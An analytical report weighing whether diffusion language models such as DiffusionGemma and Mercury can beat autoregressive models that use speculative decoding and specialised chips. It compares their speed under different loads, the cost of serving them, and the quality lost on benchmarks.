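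Gemma 4 loads 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, but a 256-token canvas needs about 84, more than ten times as many. If each token's experts were chosen independently at random, the canvas would need practically all 128, so the tokens in a passage evidently tend to share experts. *Dynamic Expert Sharing* (2026) reports that the number of experts grows nearly linearly as more tokens are decoded together, a problem it calls "expert explosion". It proposes choosing one compact set of experts for a whole block. On LLaDA2.0-Mini, this cut the number of experts loaded by up to 55% and the delay by up to 38%, while keeping up to 99% of the accuracy. *dMoE* (2026) also treats the number of distinct experts as the main bottleneck and trains the model to use fewer.

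In Google's timings, a DiffusionGemma step takes 3.2 times as long on the processor as a Gemma 4 step. The expert layers run 4.3 times slower and attention 4 times slower. Drawing the tokens takes 3.06 milliseconds instead of 0.56, because the software must process probabilities for 262,000 vocabulary entries at each of 256 positions. With fixed overheads included, which are the same for both models, DiffusionGemma yields nearly 20 tokens per pass but is only 7.1 times as fast. Google estimates that the corresponding layers in a dense model would slow down by less than a factor of two.

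Experts also make batching less effective for autoregressive models. Unrelated requests need different experts, so a batch of 32 could easily require most of the 128. Each token also uses only 3.85 billion of the model's 25.2 billion weights, so the batch must be larger before the calculating units are fully used. If both kinds of model have to load every expert, the crossover rises from 23 requests for a dense model to about 150, in proportion to the ratio of total to active weights. A mixture of experts therefore reduces diffusion's advantage for one user but in theory extends it to larger batches, although the crossovers measured so far are well below 150.

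### Speeds measured for a single user

A model's speed is the number of tokens it finishes per pass divided by the time per pass. In a recent talk, Deng Zhijie of Shanghai Jiao Tong University stressed that tokens per pass alone is a poor measure of real speed (张, 2026, *上海交大邓志杰：扩散语言模型，怎样才能又快又好*). Most of the speeds in his talk, including 746 tokens per second on two H100s, came from tests with one request at a time. This is the usual way to test diffusion models and the one that favours them most.

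Three sets of speed figures have been published for DiffusionGemma, all for an H100 serving one request. In June, the vLLM and Google DeepMind teams announced support for the model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and measured 1,008 tokens per second. They put this at about 5 times the speed of a standard autoregressive baseline and 2.6 times that of one with multi-token prediction. Google's launch chart, which The Decoder reproduces, shows 1,107 tokens per second for DiffusionGemma and 303 for Gemma 4. The August report gives DiffusionGemma's average over seven benchmarks as 1,479, and lists 303 as the speed of Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction.

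| Figures | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 without multi-token prediction | Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM and Google DeepMind teams, June | 1,008 | about 200 (implied) | about 390 (implied) |
| Google's launch chart, June | 1,107 | not given | 303 |
| *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, August | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The advantage over multi-token prediction thus ranges from 2.6 to 4.9 times, depending on the test. Part of the rise between June and August may come from better software and part from the choice of texts, since predictable text needs fewer steps. In the August tests, speed ranged from 951 tokens per second on competitive programming to 1,866 on school mathematics, both in thinking mode. According to the August report, Gemma 4 generates only 1.4 tokens per pass with multi-token prediction, compared with 3 to 6 for the best speculative decoding, so a stronger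 drafter would reduce the advantage.

DiffusionGemma's answers are also shorter, which further reduces the time users wait for a complete answer. Across the seven benchmarks, it generated an average of 4,001 tokens, including thinking, while Gemma 4 generated 7,207. At the measured speeds, an average answer takes 2.7 seconds with DiffusionGemma and about 24 seconds with Gemma 4. However, the shorter reasoning somewhat reduces accuracy, so these times are not for equally good answers.

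Speeds on hosted services are harder to interpret. Google's researchers could not run Inception's Mercury 2, so they sent requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. By fitting the response times to the numbers of input and output tokens, they estimated a speed of 600 tokens per second at high reasoning effort. Inception advertises about 1,000, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis found a median of about 987. Different hardware, software or test texts could explain the difference. Google's claim that DiffusionGemma is about 2.5 times as fast as Mercury 2 therefore rests on comparing a processor reserved for one request with a public service under unknown load.

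### What happens under load

In its documentation, Google aims DiffusionGemma at local use with few simultaneous requests and warns of diminishing returns under heavy cloud traffic. The Decoder reports that with many parallel requests, the model can raise costs. vLLM's serving recipe limits the model to four requests at a time.

In the August report, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,024, DiffusionGemma delivered more speed per user and more total output than Gemma 4 until about 32 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, Gemma 4 produced more in total. Google had not tuned the software for batches, and it expects a large gain from one simple change, considering only the most likely tokens when sampling. DiffusionGemma's advantage could therefore probably extend beyond 32 requests. Nobody has yet published the tuned result, though Google would have an obvious interest in publishing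 it if it were impressive.

Older models fared much worse. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a block diffusion model of 7 billion parameters with the autoregressive Llama 3.1 8B. When the diffusion model accepted several confident tokens per step, it was faster only up to a batch size of 4 with a 40-token prompt and 2 with a 920-token prompt. The earlier crossover with the longer prompt is weak evidence against the argument about long contexts, because a cache for 920 tokens is only about 1% of the size of Llama's weights, too small for the effect to show. The tests also used a general-purpose library instead of a specialised serving program, so the results are better evidence about the models than about what a large company could achieve.

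Kim and colleagues likewise found that batching helped autoregression more than diffusion at every prompt length they tried. On one A100 processor with a short prompt, autoregressive throughput kept rising up to a batch of 16, while diffusion throughput levelled off at around 8 and stayed much lower. However, their diffusion model finished only one token per step on average, so it did all the extra computation of diffusion without saving any passes. The test is therefore weak evidence about a model that finishes 20 tokens per step.

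Studies from 2026 still find that diffusion gains little from large batches. *Sangam* (2026) compared the speed of two diffusion models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with that of their autoregressive counterparts. The diffusion models' step time rose so steeply with batch size that total output stopped growing beyond a few requests, while the autoregressive models kept gaining up to a batch of 64. In *Flash-dLLM* (2026), increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 raised the fastest method's output only from 56.0 to 199.8 tokens per second, and a batch of 16 already reached 93% of the higher figure.

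Better scheduling increases the throughput of diffusion models. *FlowBlock* (2026) reached 1,471 tokens per second at a batch size of 32 on a programming benchmark, almost three times the best result of the diffusion model LLaDA-2.1. Its comparisons are with other diffusion systems, so they don't show whether diffusion is faster than autoregression at that batch size.

The best evidence for diffusion under load comes from *Optimus* (2026), a serving system that adjusts how many positions the model processes at once to how busy the processor is. With few requests, it processes chunks of 32 tokens to use idle processing units. As the batch grows, it moves to chunks of 16 and then 8, because smaller chunks waste less computation on tokens the model can't finalize yet. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Optimus was 5.59 times as fast as autoregression for one request. At a batch of 256, autoregression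 led by only 9.3%. The paper attributes this gap to the extra computation diffusion needs to update the KV cache.

That decline is much gentler than in the idealised calculation, because the calculation keeps the canvas fixed at 256 tokens. If the result holds for larger models, a developer could use diffusion when traffic is light and lose little when it is heavy. But the result comes from a small model with short chunks, and it does not make diffusion cheaper at full load. The paper argues that a batch of 256 is uncommon in practice, whereas Google's documentation describes cloud services that batch thousands of requests. Both could be right about different services, and popular flagship models are the most likely to have long queues of requests to batch.

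### Who would pay for speed

A busy service may still have reason to use diffusion, because some customers will pay extra for a quick answer. A response of 128,000 tokens, the longest that GPT-6 Astra allows, would take seven minutes at 303 tokens per second and under a minute and a half at 1,479. The difference matters to a programmer waiting to continue, but much less when the model works in the background, as it does for many of the longest reasoning jobs.

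An agent has to wait for the model more often, because each call must finish before the next step can begin. But it also waits for web pages to load and tests to run. If an agent spends 60% of its time generating text, making generation five times as fast shortens a 100-second job to 52 seconds. The other steps can even take longer than generation. In Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, a company that makes search software for smart glasses reports that Mercury 3 takes a median of 0.9 seconds to generate an answer, out of 2.2 seconds for the whole response.

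Conversation has the tightest limits on response time. Inception lists voice agents, tutoring, customer support and live search among its early uses, and it sells a separate version of Mercury for voice. Its customers describe answers that arrive in about a second, in products that would seem broken if the delay were five seconds. Inception selected these testimonials, so they can't show how large the market is. They do show demand for a small or fast model, but a flagship model's customers will usually wait for a better answer.

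Local users benefit most clearly, because their processor nearly always serves one request at a time. The Decoder reports more than 700 tokens per second on a GeForce RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, and 150 on Nvidia's small DGX Spark computer. But frontier developers run their flagship models in data centres, where processors seldom serve just one user.

Generating rollouts, the complete outputs that training then scores, often takes up much of the training time in reinforcement learning, and long chains of thought increase that time. Autoregression suits most of this work because a developer can generate thousands of rollouts in large batches, and total output matters more than how soon any one rollout finishes. Towards the end of a round, however, most rollouts have finished and a few very long ones hold up the next update. Batches are then small, and diffusion could shorten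 the wait.

The share of a developer's inference spending that goes to lightly loaded processors therefore matters more than the total. If that share were a tenth and diffusion cut it by 80%, the whole bill would fall by 8%. That may not be enough to justify retraining a flagship model, especially if some quality were lost. Developers seldom publish such a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether a tenth is too high or too low. Long contexts could raise the share, because their large caches limit batch size even when many users are waiting.

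### What Mercury 3's price reveals

Inception charges $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens for Mercury 3, and it halved both prices at launch. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch price for output tokens is lower than those of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Inception has not said how long the discount will last. The price alone can't show that diffusion has made generation cheaper.

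A price includes a profit margin or a subsidy. A young company may sell below cost to win customers, while an established one may charge well above cost because its customers already depend on it. Constantin also places the launch price among wider price cuts across the industry, including cuts for autoregressive models. Even a fair comparison of prices per token can mislead about the price of a finished task, because models differ in how many tokens they generate.

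Inception's published figures are not enough to work out what its model costs to run. At the advertised 1,068 tokens per second, one continuous stream produces about 3.8 million tokens per hour. Those tokens bring in $2.69 at the list price or $1.35 at the launch price, plus whatever customers pay for input. Whether that covers the cost of the processor depends on how many streams share it and how much each slows down as others join. Inception says only that it measured the speed on Nvidia processors. Estimating the cost would also require knowing which processors it used, how many each copy of the model occupies, and the copy's total output when they are fully loaded.

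## Faster left-to-right decoding as the rival solution

A developer can make its flagship model answer sooner by changing only how it serves the model. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a tier in August that runs it up to 14 times as fast. Sol was OpenAI's most intelligent model at the time, so customers no longer had to choose a smaller model to get faster answers.

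Diffusion therefore has to compete with autoregressive models that already use the best serving methods. Comparing it with plain one-token-at-a-time generation flatters it.

### How checking keeps the output exact

An autoregressive model needs one pass per token to write a text, but it can check a finished draft in a single pass, because every position's earlier tokens are already there. Speculative decoding exploits this difference. Each round has four steps:

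1. The drafter proposes *g* tokens, drawing each one from its own distribution *q*.
2. The main model runs once over the whole draft. This gives its own distribution *p* at every drafted position and at the position after the last.
3. The software goes through the draft from left to right and accepts each token *x* with probability min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the distribution *p*′ below. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token drawn from *p*.

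$$p'(x) = \frac{\max(0,\ p(x)-q(x))}{\sum_{v}\max(0,\ p(v)-q(v))}$$

Suppose that after "the shop" the main model gives "sells" a probability of 70% and "sold" 30%, while the drafter gives each 50%. The drafter proposes "sells" in 50% of rounds, and the software always accepts it. When the drafter proposes "sold", the software accepts it with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so "sold" is accepted in 30% of all rounds. In the remaining 20%, the software rejects "sold" and replaces it with "sells", the only word to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the main model did. The output is therefore "sells" 70% of the time and "sold" 30%, which matches the main model's probabilities.

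The same sum works for any vocabulary. A token is output by acceptance with probability min(*p*, *q*) and by replacement with probability *p* − min(*p*, *q*), which add up to *p*. A poor drafter therefore wastes time but can't change the distribution of the text. *XPress* (2026) notes that if the main model always picks its most likely token instead of sampling, the accepted tokens are identical to the ones it would have written alone. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) credits the method to two 2023 papers, one by Leviathan and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues.

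### How many tokens a draft yields

Every round produces at least one token, because the main model supplies one whatever happens to the draft. If each drafted token has the same independent chance *a* of acceptance, the round produces a second token with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass of the main model is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g = \frac{1-a^{g+1}}{1-a}$$

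With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a draft of 8 tokens, this comes to (1 − 0.134)/0.2, or about 4.3. Longer drafts add little unless the acceptance rate is very high:

| Acceptance rate | Draft of 8 tokens | Draft of 16 tokens | Unlimited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 6.1 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 95% | 7.4 | 11.6 | 20.0 |

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* puts the best current methods at 3 to 6 tokens per pass. With drafts of 8 tokens, that range corresponds to acceptance rates between about 68% and 89%.

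Drafting also takes time. *DSpark* (2026), which introduced a drafter that several 2026 models use, gives the time per token as the drafting time plus the checking time, divided by the number of tokens produced. If the drafter works one token at a time and each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, drafting eight tokens makes each round 40% longer, and producing 4.3 tokens per round gives a 3.1-fold speedup. Drafting 16 tokens would reduce the speedup to 2.7-fold. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes the same tradeoff and warns that the formula predicts when drafting helps but does not guarantee a fixed speedup in every deployment.

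### Drafters that come with the model

Multi-token prediction builds the drafter into the model. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) describes it as a chain of small heads, each predicting one further token from the previous head's internal state. The heads can be small because the main model has already processed the context and passes on the result. *Adaptive Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) says that frontier models now ship with such modules, citing DeepSeek, and that developers can turn existing models into drafters of this kind without changing their architecture.

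There is less evidence that closed flagship models use drafting. It could explain the speed of OpenAI's Fast mode, but so could smaller batches. Drafting can double or triple the speed without changing the output distribution, so it would be surprising if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't use it.

Gemma 4's built-in module is a weak example. In Google's test, Gemma 4 generated 1.4 tokens per pass with drafts of 4 tokens, which by the formula implies an acceptance rate of only about 29%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the measured speed rose by 49%, and generating 40% more tokens per pass can't explain all of that increase.

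Open developers have begun to replace these modules. DeepSeek trained the one in its V3 model together with the rest of the network throughout pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a later model, describes a replacement drafter called DSpark. DeepSeek first trains the drafter with the pretrained model frozen, then continues training it alongside the model during post-training, without letting the drafter's training alter the model. The company uses DSpark both to serve customers and to generate reinforcement-learning rollouts. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a 285-billion-parameter model whose developers also adopted DSpark, because it was faster than multi-token prediction in a comparison on six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

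### Diffusion as the drafter

DSpark drafts with a small network that works much like a diffusion model. A block-diffusion drafter takes the last token from the main model, followed by a row of blanks, and fills in all the blanks in one pass. *ReAnchor* (2026) explains that the drafter also receives internal states from the main model, so it doesn't have to work out the context itself. A block-diffusion drafter's time stays nearly constant as the draft gets longer, while an autoregressive drafter's time grows, according to *Bastion* (2026). In the example above, drafting eight tokens would take 5% of the time of a main pass instead of 40%, and the speedup would rise from 3.1 to 4.1 if the acceptance rate stayed the same.

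The acceptance rate usually falls at later positions in a block. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) points out that each position's prediction depends on the context but not on the tokens the drafter chose earlier in the block, so the drafter can propose "she sell", just as a diffusion model can. The main model accepts "she" and rejects "sell", and the software discards everything after it. Later positions are rejected more often because they depend on more choices that the drafter couldn't take into account. Drafters that let later positions attend to earlier ones also have trouble, which *SpecBlock* (2026) attributes to dilution, since each position's influence shrinks as the text before it grows.

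A clash of this kind can end up in the answer if the model reasons by diffusion, but in a drafter it only wastes time.

DSpark reduces the clashes with a small sequential component that adjusts each position's probabilities according to the token just before it. For example, "sells" becomes more likely after "she". Another component estimates how likely the main model is to accept each token, and the software drops the end of the draft if it is likely to be rejected, before the main model checks the rest. Other groups' methods draft a tree of alternatives, so the main model can follow a second branch where it rejects the first. *Cost-Aware Diffusion Draft Trees for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that, on mathematics problems, small trees were enough when the drafter was confident, but larger trees kept helping when it was uncertain. *AdaSpark* (2026) learns while serving how large a tree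 is worth checking.

Draft length can also vary with traffic. *Hybrid Spark* notes that a processor can check extra tokens with almost no delay only when it is lightly loaded. DeepSeek's software therefore sets each request's draft length from measured speed curves and the current load. When the processor is busy, it can check fewer draft tokens, which moves the service back towards ordinary batched decoding.

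The largest published test is on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that a DSpark drafter trained by the company Inferact raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB300 processors. The main model accepted about 4.7 tokens per step on coding and other predictable text, but 2.6 on creative writing. AMD's *Kimi-K3 (optimized build)* includes the same kind of drafter in its instructions for AMD hardware.

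One of the strongest open models can therefore already run with a diffusion component. Closed developers could do the same without announcing it, but that would be weak evidence that level 3 is near. A drafter like DeepSeek's, which uses three transformer blocks to propose five tokens at a time, gives engineers some practice with parallel prediction but can't show whether diffusion can sustain a long argument.

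### Chips that shorten each pass

Drafting reduces the number of passes, while specialised hardware shortens each pass by cutting the time spent fetching weights. The chip company Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that the weights stay in this memory while tokens move through the model's layers, and that a large model's layers are split across several wafers. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, puts the wafer's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a typical GB300.

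Autoregressive models on Cerebras chips have reached speeds usually cited as an argument for diffusion. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reported around 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a research preview for Pro subscribers of a smaller coding model that exceeds 1,000 tokens per second. Cerebras says it serves Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens per second using speculative decoding.

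Ultrafast serves a frontier developer's best model on this hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. If that is 14 times the standard speed, the standard speed is about 54. A response of 128,000 tokens would take 40 minutes at 54 tokens per second and just under 3 minutes at 750. Even if a diffusion flagship matched the 1,479 tokens per second of the far smaller DiffusionGemma, it would save less than another minute and a half, and OpenAI would have to retrain its most valuable product to get there.

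These speeds are maximums reported by the companies themselves. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that OpenAI gave no way to judge how many requests reach the top speed, and no price or general release date. Faster generation also does not remove other delays. In Cerebras' own test on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office tasks, Ultrafast finished jobs 5.6 times as fast as standard Sol. VentureBeat reports that a 500-token response from Kimi K2.6 took 5.6 seconds, although generating 500 tokens at the advertised speed takes only half a second. Most of the remaining time must have gone to reading the input or thinking before the response.

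The weak point of this approach is its cost. OpenAI said in February that GPUs still produced the most cost-effective tokens for broad use, and presented Cerebras as an addition for work that needs very fast responses. A Cerebras executive told VentureBeat that one serving unit takes up about 20 racks and processes different users' requests in different layers of the model at the same time. Ultrafast began with a small group of customers partly because capacity was scarce.

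Supply is growing, though. Diario TI reports that OpenAI agreed in January to take 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages up to 2028. In November, Cerebras began using AMD graphics processors to read prompts so that its wafers only had to generate text. Talpade reports five times the throughput per megawatt on gpt-oss-120B with no loss of speed, but the comparison is with Cerebras' earlier setup, so it can't show whether wafers have become cheaper than graphics processors. Investing News Network's *Cerebras and NVIDIA Collaborate to Accelerate Agentic Inference* describes a multiyear agreement to pair Nvidia's processors with Cerebras' wafers in the same way.

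Diffusion probably speeds up decoding less on such chips. It is fast on a graphics processor because it uses compute units that would otherwise sit idle waiting for memory, and on a wafer they wait much less. Producing several tokens per pass must still help somewhat, since Cerebras uses speculative decoding for Kimi K2.6.

### Whether drafting has reached its ceiling

Supporters of diffusion can reply that drafting has a limit, and that diffusion has already passed it for single users. They are right about tokens per pass. To match DiffusionGemma's 20 tokens per pass, a drafter with a 97% acceptance rate would have to propose 29 tokens at a time, and at 95% no draft would be long enough. Diffusion avoids this limit because no second model has to accept its text.

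Current drafters could yield more tokens per pass if they could draft further ahead. *Ceiling-Clipped Acceptance Histograms Indicate Stranded Speed-up in Block-Diffusion Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites a test on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, in which the main model accepted the drafter's entire block 35.7% of the time. The block had eight positions, seven of them drafted, so the average acceptance rate was about 86% per token if all positions were equally hard. By the formula, an unlimited draft would raise the yield from about 5 tokens per pass to 7. Real text alternates between easy and hard stretches, so drafts that lengthen only in the easy ones could gain more. But giving an existing drafter a longer block made it slower, because drafters don't generalise to blocks longer than those they trained on. *ReAnchor* instead drafts several blocks at once, reusing internal states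 that the main model computed for rejected tokens.

The gap in speed is much smaller than the gap in tokens per pass, because each pass of a diffusion model takes longer. Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second without drafting. If it had a drafter that yielded 3 to 6 tokens per pass, and if drafting and checking took no extra time, it would reach about 610 to 1,220 tokens per second. DiffusionGemma, at 1,479, would then be 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast. Google measured a factor of 4.9, but against the weak built-in module. Those assumptions about the drafter favor drafting, because checking several tokens makes a mixture-of-experts model load more experts. If Gemma 4 gained the same factor of 3.1 as Kimi K3, it would reach about 640 tokens per second, and DiffusionGemma would be 2.3 times as fast.

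That lead could grow, because drawing tokens takes about a quarter of each DiffusionGemma step and Google wrote that part with standard software components instead of hand-tuned code. Still, for a single user, a twofold speedup is a more realistic estimate of what a developer would gain by switching than the sevenfold speedup over plain decoding.

Whether a twofold speedup matters depends mostly on how many thinking tokens the model generates before it replies. A spoken answer of 100 tokens takes 0.16 seconds at 640 tokens per second and 0.07 at 1,479, a difference nobody would notice. With 4,000 tokens of thinking first, the wait before the answer drops from 6.3 seconds to 2.7, which would matter in a conversation or while a programmer is editing code. An agent that makes dozens of such calls in sequence would save minutes.

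Drafters do badly on more open-ended writing, but diffusion doesn't clearly have an advantage there. With thinking turned off, DiffusionGemma drops from 24.3 tokens per pass on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, to 9.0 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions.

Diffusion's remaining speed advantage is most useful to people who run models locally, since they don't have wafer-scale chips at home. The Decoder reports that even for these users, Google recommends the regular Gemma 4 models when quality matters most.

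## Whether diffusion models can match the quality of the best models

Doubling a flagship model's speed would not make up for noticeably worse answers. Diffusion models have matched small autoregressive models on some tests, but their published scores are far below those of the flagships. The forecast depends on how much of that gap comes from diffusion itself and how much comes from the modest effort developers have put into it so far.

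### What Gemma 4 lost in the conversion

Google made DiffusionGemma by retraining a finished Gemma 4 model, then ran both on the same 20 benchmarks. This is the cleanest published comparison because the two models share the same size, architecture and original training. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* also gives scores for the retrained weights in autoregressive mode, which helps show how much of the quality loss comes from retraining and how much from diffusion decoding. The scores below are with thinking turned on. Codeforces is a rating, and the rest are percentages.

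| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, autoregressive mode | DiffusionGemma, diffusion mode | Loss from Gemma 4 to diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | questions about images | 73.8 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 19.5 |
| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 19.2 |
| BigBench Extra Hard | mixed reasoning puzzles | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 17.2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | customer-service agent | 43.0 | 33.8 | 28.1 | 14.9 |
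| Tau2 Retail | customer-service agent | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 14.0 |
| Putnam | university competition mathematics | 81.0 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 13.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 9.1 |
| LBPP | programming | 89.5 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 8.5 |
| MGSM | school mathematics in several languages | 92.9 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | harder programming problems | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 8.0 |
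| Tau2 Airline | customer-service agent | 76.0 | 72.0 | 69.0 | 7.0 |
| HiddenMath | Google's private mathematics set | 87.2 | 85.4 | 80.6 | 6.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 5.0 |
| MMMLU | general knowledge in many languages | 86.3 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval | short programming problems | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.5 | 4.3 |
| BigCodeBench | programming with software libraries | 50.2 | 47.7 | 46.0 | 4.2 |
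| Natural2Code | Google's private programming set | 96.3 | 96.2 | 94.0 | 2.3 |
| IFEval | following detailed instructions | 98.7 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.4 |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 1718 | 1569 | 1429 | 289 |

The MMMU-Pro figure is misleading because DiffusionGemma sometimes fails to write the tag that closes its thinking when a prompt contains images, even if its reasoning was correct. Google found the fault too late to fix it. With thinking turned off, the loss on that benchmark is 6.5 points. The average loss across the 18 benchmarks other than MMMU-Pro and the Codeforces rating is about 8 points.

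DiffusionGemma's loss relative to Gemma 4 is largest on competition mathematics, hard puzzles and two of the three agent tests, where a model has to get a long series of steps right. The loss is almost zero on school mathematics. The exact size of the AIME gap is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, but DiffusionGemma also scores lower on the other hard benchmarks. When scores are close to 100%, a small drop can mean a large increase in mistakes. For example, Gemma 4 failed 2 of HumanEval's 164 problems, while DiffusionGemma failed 9.

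### Retraining, short answers and diffusion itself

When the retrained weights are used to generate text autoregressively, from left to right, they score 3.9 points below Gemma 4 on average over the same 18 benchmarks, compared with 8.3 points below in diffusion mode. Autoregressive mode therefore recovers slightly more than half of the loss. That share varies a lot between tasks. It recovers 15.1 of the 19.2 points lost on AIME, but only 3.9 of the 14 lost on the retail agent test. Retraining seems to have damaged the model's agent skills in both modes, whereas most of the loss on competition mathematics comes from generating by diffusion.

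Differences in output length make it harder to compare the quality of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma averages 5,184 tokens per problem in autoregressive mode, compared with 7,207 for Gemma 4, and writes even less in diffusion mode. A model that writes less has fewer chances to check its work. The second training stage roughly halved the length of DiffusionGemma's output.

The AIME scores with thinking turned off support the same conclusion. Gemma 4 scores 80.0, while the retrained weights score 57.5 in autoregressive mode and 50.8 in diffusion mode. Most of the loss remains when the retrained model writes from left to right, so diffusion can't be the direct cause of that part. Gemma 4 writes about 1,800 tokens per problem in this setting, and the retrained weights write about 1,000. The shorter output is an obvious possible cause, but these scores can't prove it.

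Google attributes the overall gap to four decisions: starting from autoregressive weights instead of training for diffusion from scratch, keeping the first retraining stage short to save computation, aiming the second stage at speed, and keeping a design and data mix chosen for an autoregressive model. The training curves support the explanation about the short first stage. After a quick initial rise, scores increased by a roughly constant amount each time the amount of training doubled, and the thinking scores rose faster than the others. More training would probably have narrowed the gap, but each further gain of the same size would have required doubling the amount of training again.

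Telling these causes apart would take two expensive controls: a Gemma 4 given the same extra training in autoregressive form, with the same pressure to be brief, and a diffusion model of this size trained from scratch. Until somebody runs them, the 8 points are best read as the quality lost in one cheap conversion tuned for speed. A frontier developer that cared more about quality than speed could presumably do better, though any estimate of how much better would be a guess.

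### Other diffusion models on Google's tests

Google also ran three other diffusion models, and one of them did better than DiffusionGemma on most of the tests. These are the benchmarks that every model completed:

| Benchmark | Gemma 4 (autoregressive) | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2, high effort | LLaDA 2.1 Flash | Nemotron 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 80.0 | 40.0 |
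| GPQA Diamond | 82.3 | 73.2 | 75.2 | 68.7 | 47.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 39.4 | 28.6 |
| MGSM | 92.9 | 84.8 | 91.9 | 6.8 | 69.3 |
| HumanEval | 98.8 | 94.5 | 98.2 | 90.2 | 86.0 |
| LBPP | 89.5 | 81.0 | 89.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |
| Natural2Code | 96.3 | 94.0 | 79.1 | 86.9 | 73.3 |

Inception's Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, and its Codeforces rating was 1986 against Gemma's 1718. One of Inception's competitors ran these tests, so they are good evidence that a diffusion model can handle competition mathematics and programming as well as a respectable small autoregressive model. Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so it may have needed a larger network to reach these scores.

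Mercury 2 did worse on other benchmarks. It scored 48.9 on BigBench Extra Hard, compared with 64.8 for Gemma 4, and was 17 points behind on Natural2Code. Google keeps Natural2Code private, so no outside developer could have tuned a model to it. The contrast with LiveCodeBench could come from tuning to public tests, or from a Natural2Code format that happens to suit Google's own models. On HiddenMath, which is also private, Mercury 2 was only 4.5 points behind.

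LLaDA 2.1 Flash, an open model with 100 billion parameters, solved 80% of the AIME problems but only 45% of GSM8K, a far easier set of school arithmetic problems, and 6.8% of the same kind of problems in other languages. No model that has real trouble with school arithmetic gets 80% on AIME, so something probably went wrong in the prompt or in the way the software extracted the answers. Google also ran the model in S mode, which favours speed over quality. The high AIME score is therefore more informative than the low scores, and it is 11 points above DiffusionGemma's.

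NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion can generate text autoregressively, by diffusion, or by drafting with diffusion and then checking its own draft. Google tested the diffusion mode, which averaged 941 tokens per problem. The fairer comparison is with DiffusionGemma without thinking, which writes about as much. Even in that mode, DiffusionGemma scored 50.8 to Nemotron's 40.0 on AIME and 60.6 to 28.6 on LiveCodeBench. Nemotron was also slower, finishing only 1.8 tokens per pass.

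### Mercury 2.5 and Mercury 3

Inception has claimed more for its models than others have confirmed. In September, its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* announced a 40% increase in intelligence over Mercury 2, which would make the new model comparable to GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Artificial Analysis measured nothing close to that gain on its Intelligence Index. The Spanish edition of its *Inception* lists Mercury 2 at 14 and Mercury 2.5 at 12, while the German edition lists them at 11 and 12. The editions may date from different days, and at such low scores one point is a large percentage change. Inception's composite may also contain different tests.

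According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5*, Luna scores 37 at maximum effort on version 4.3.2 of the index. Mercury 2.5's score probably comes from the same version or one close to it. Inception compared Mercury 2.5 with Luna at low effort, so its result doesn't contradict this one. But customers can raise Luna's effort, and at maximum it scores about three times as high as Mercury 2.5.

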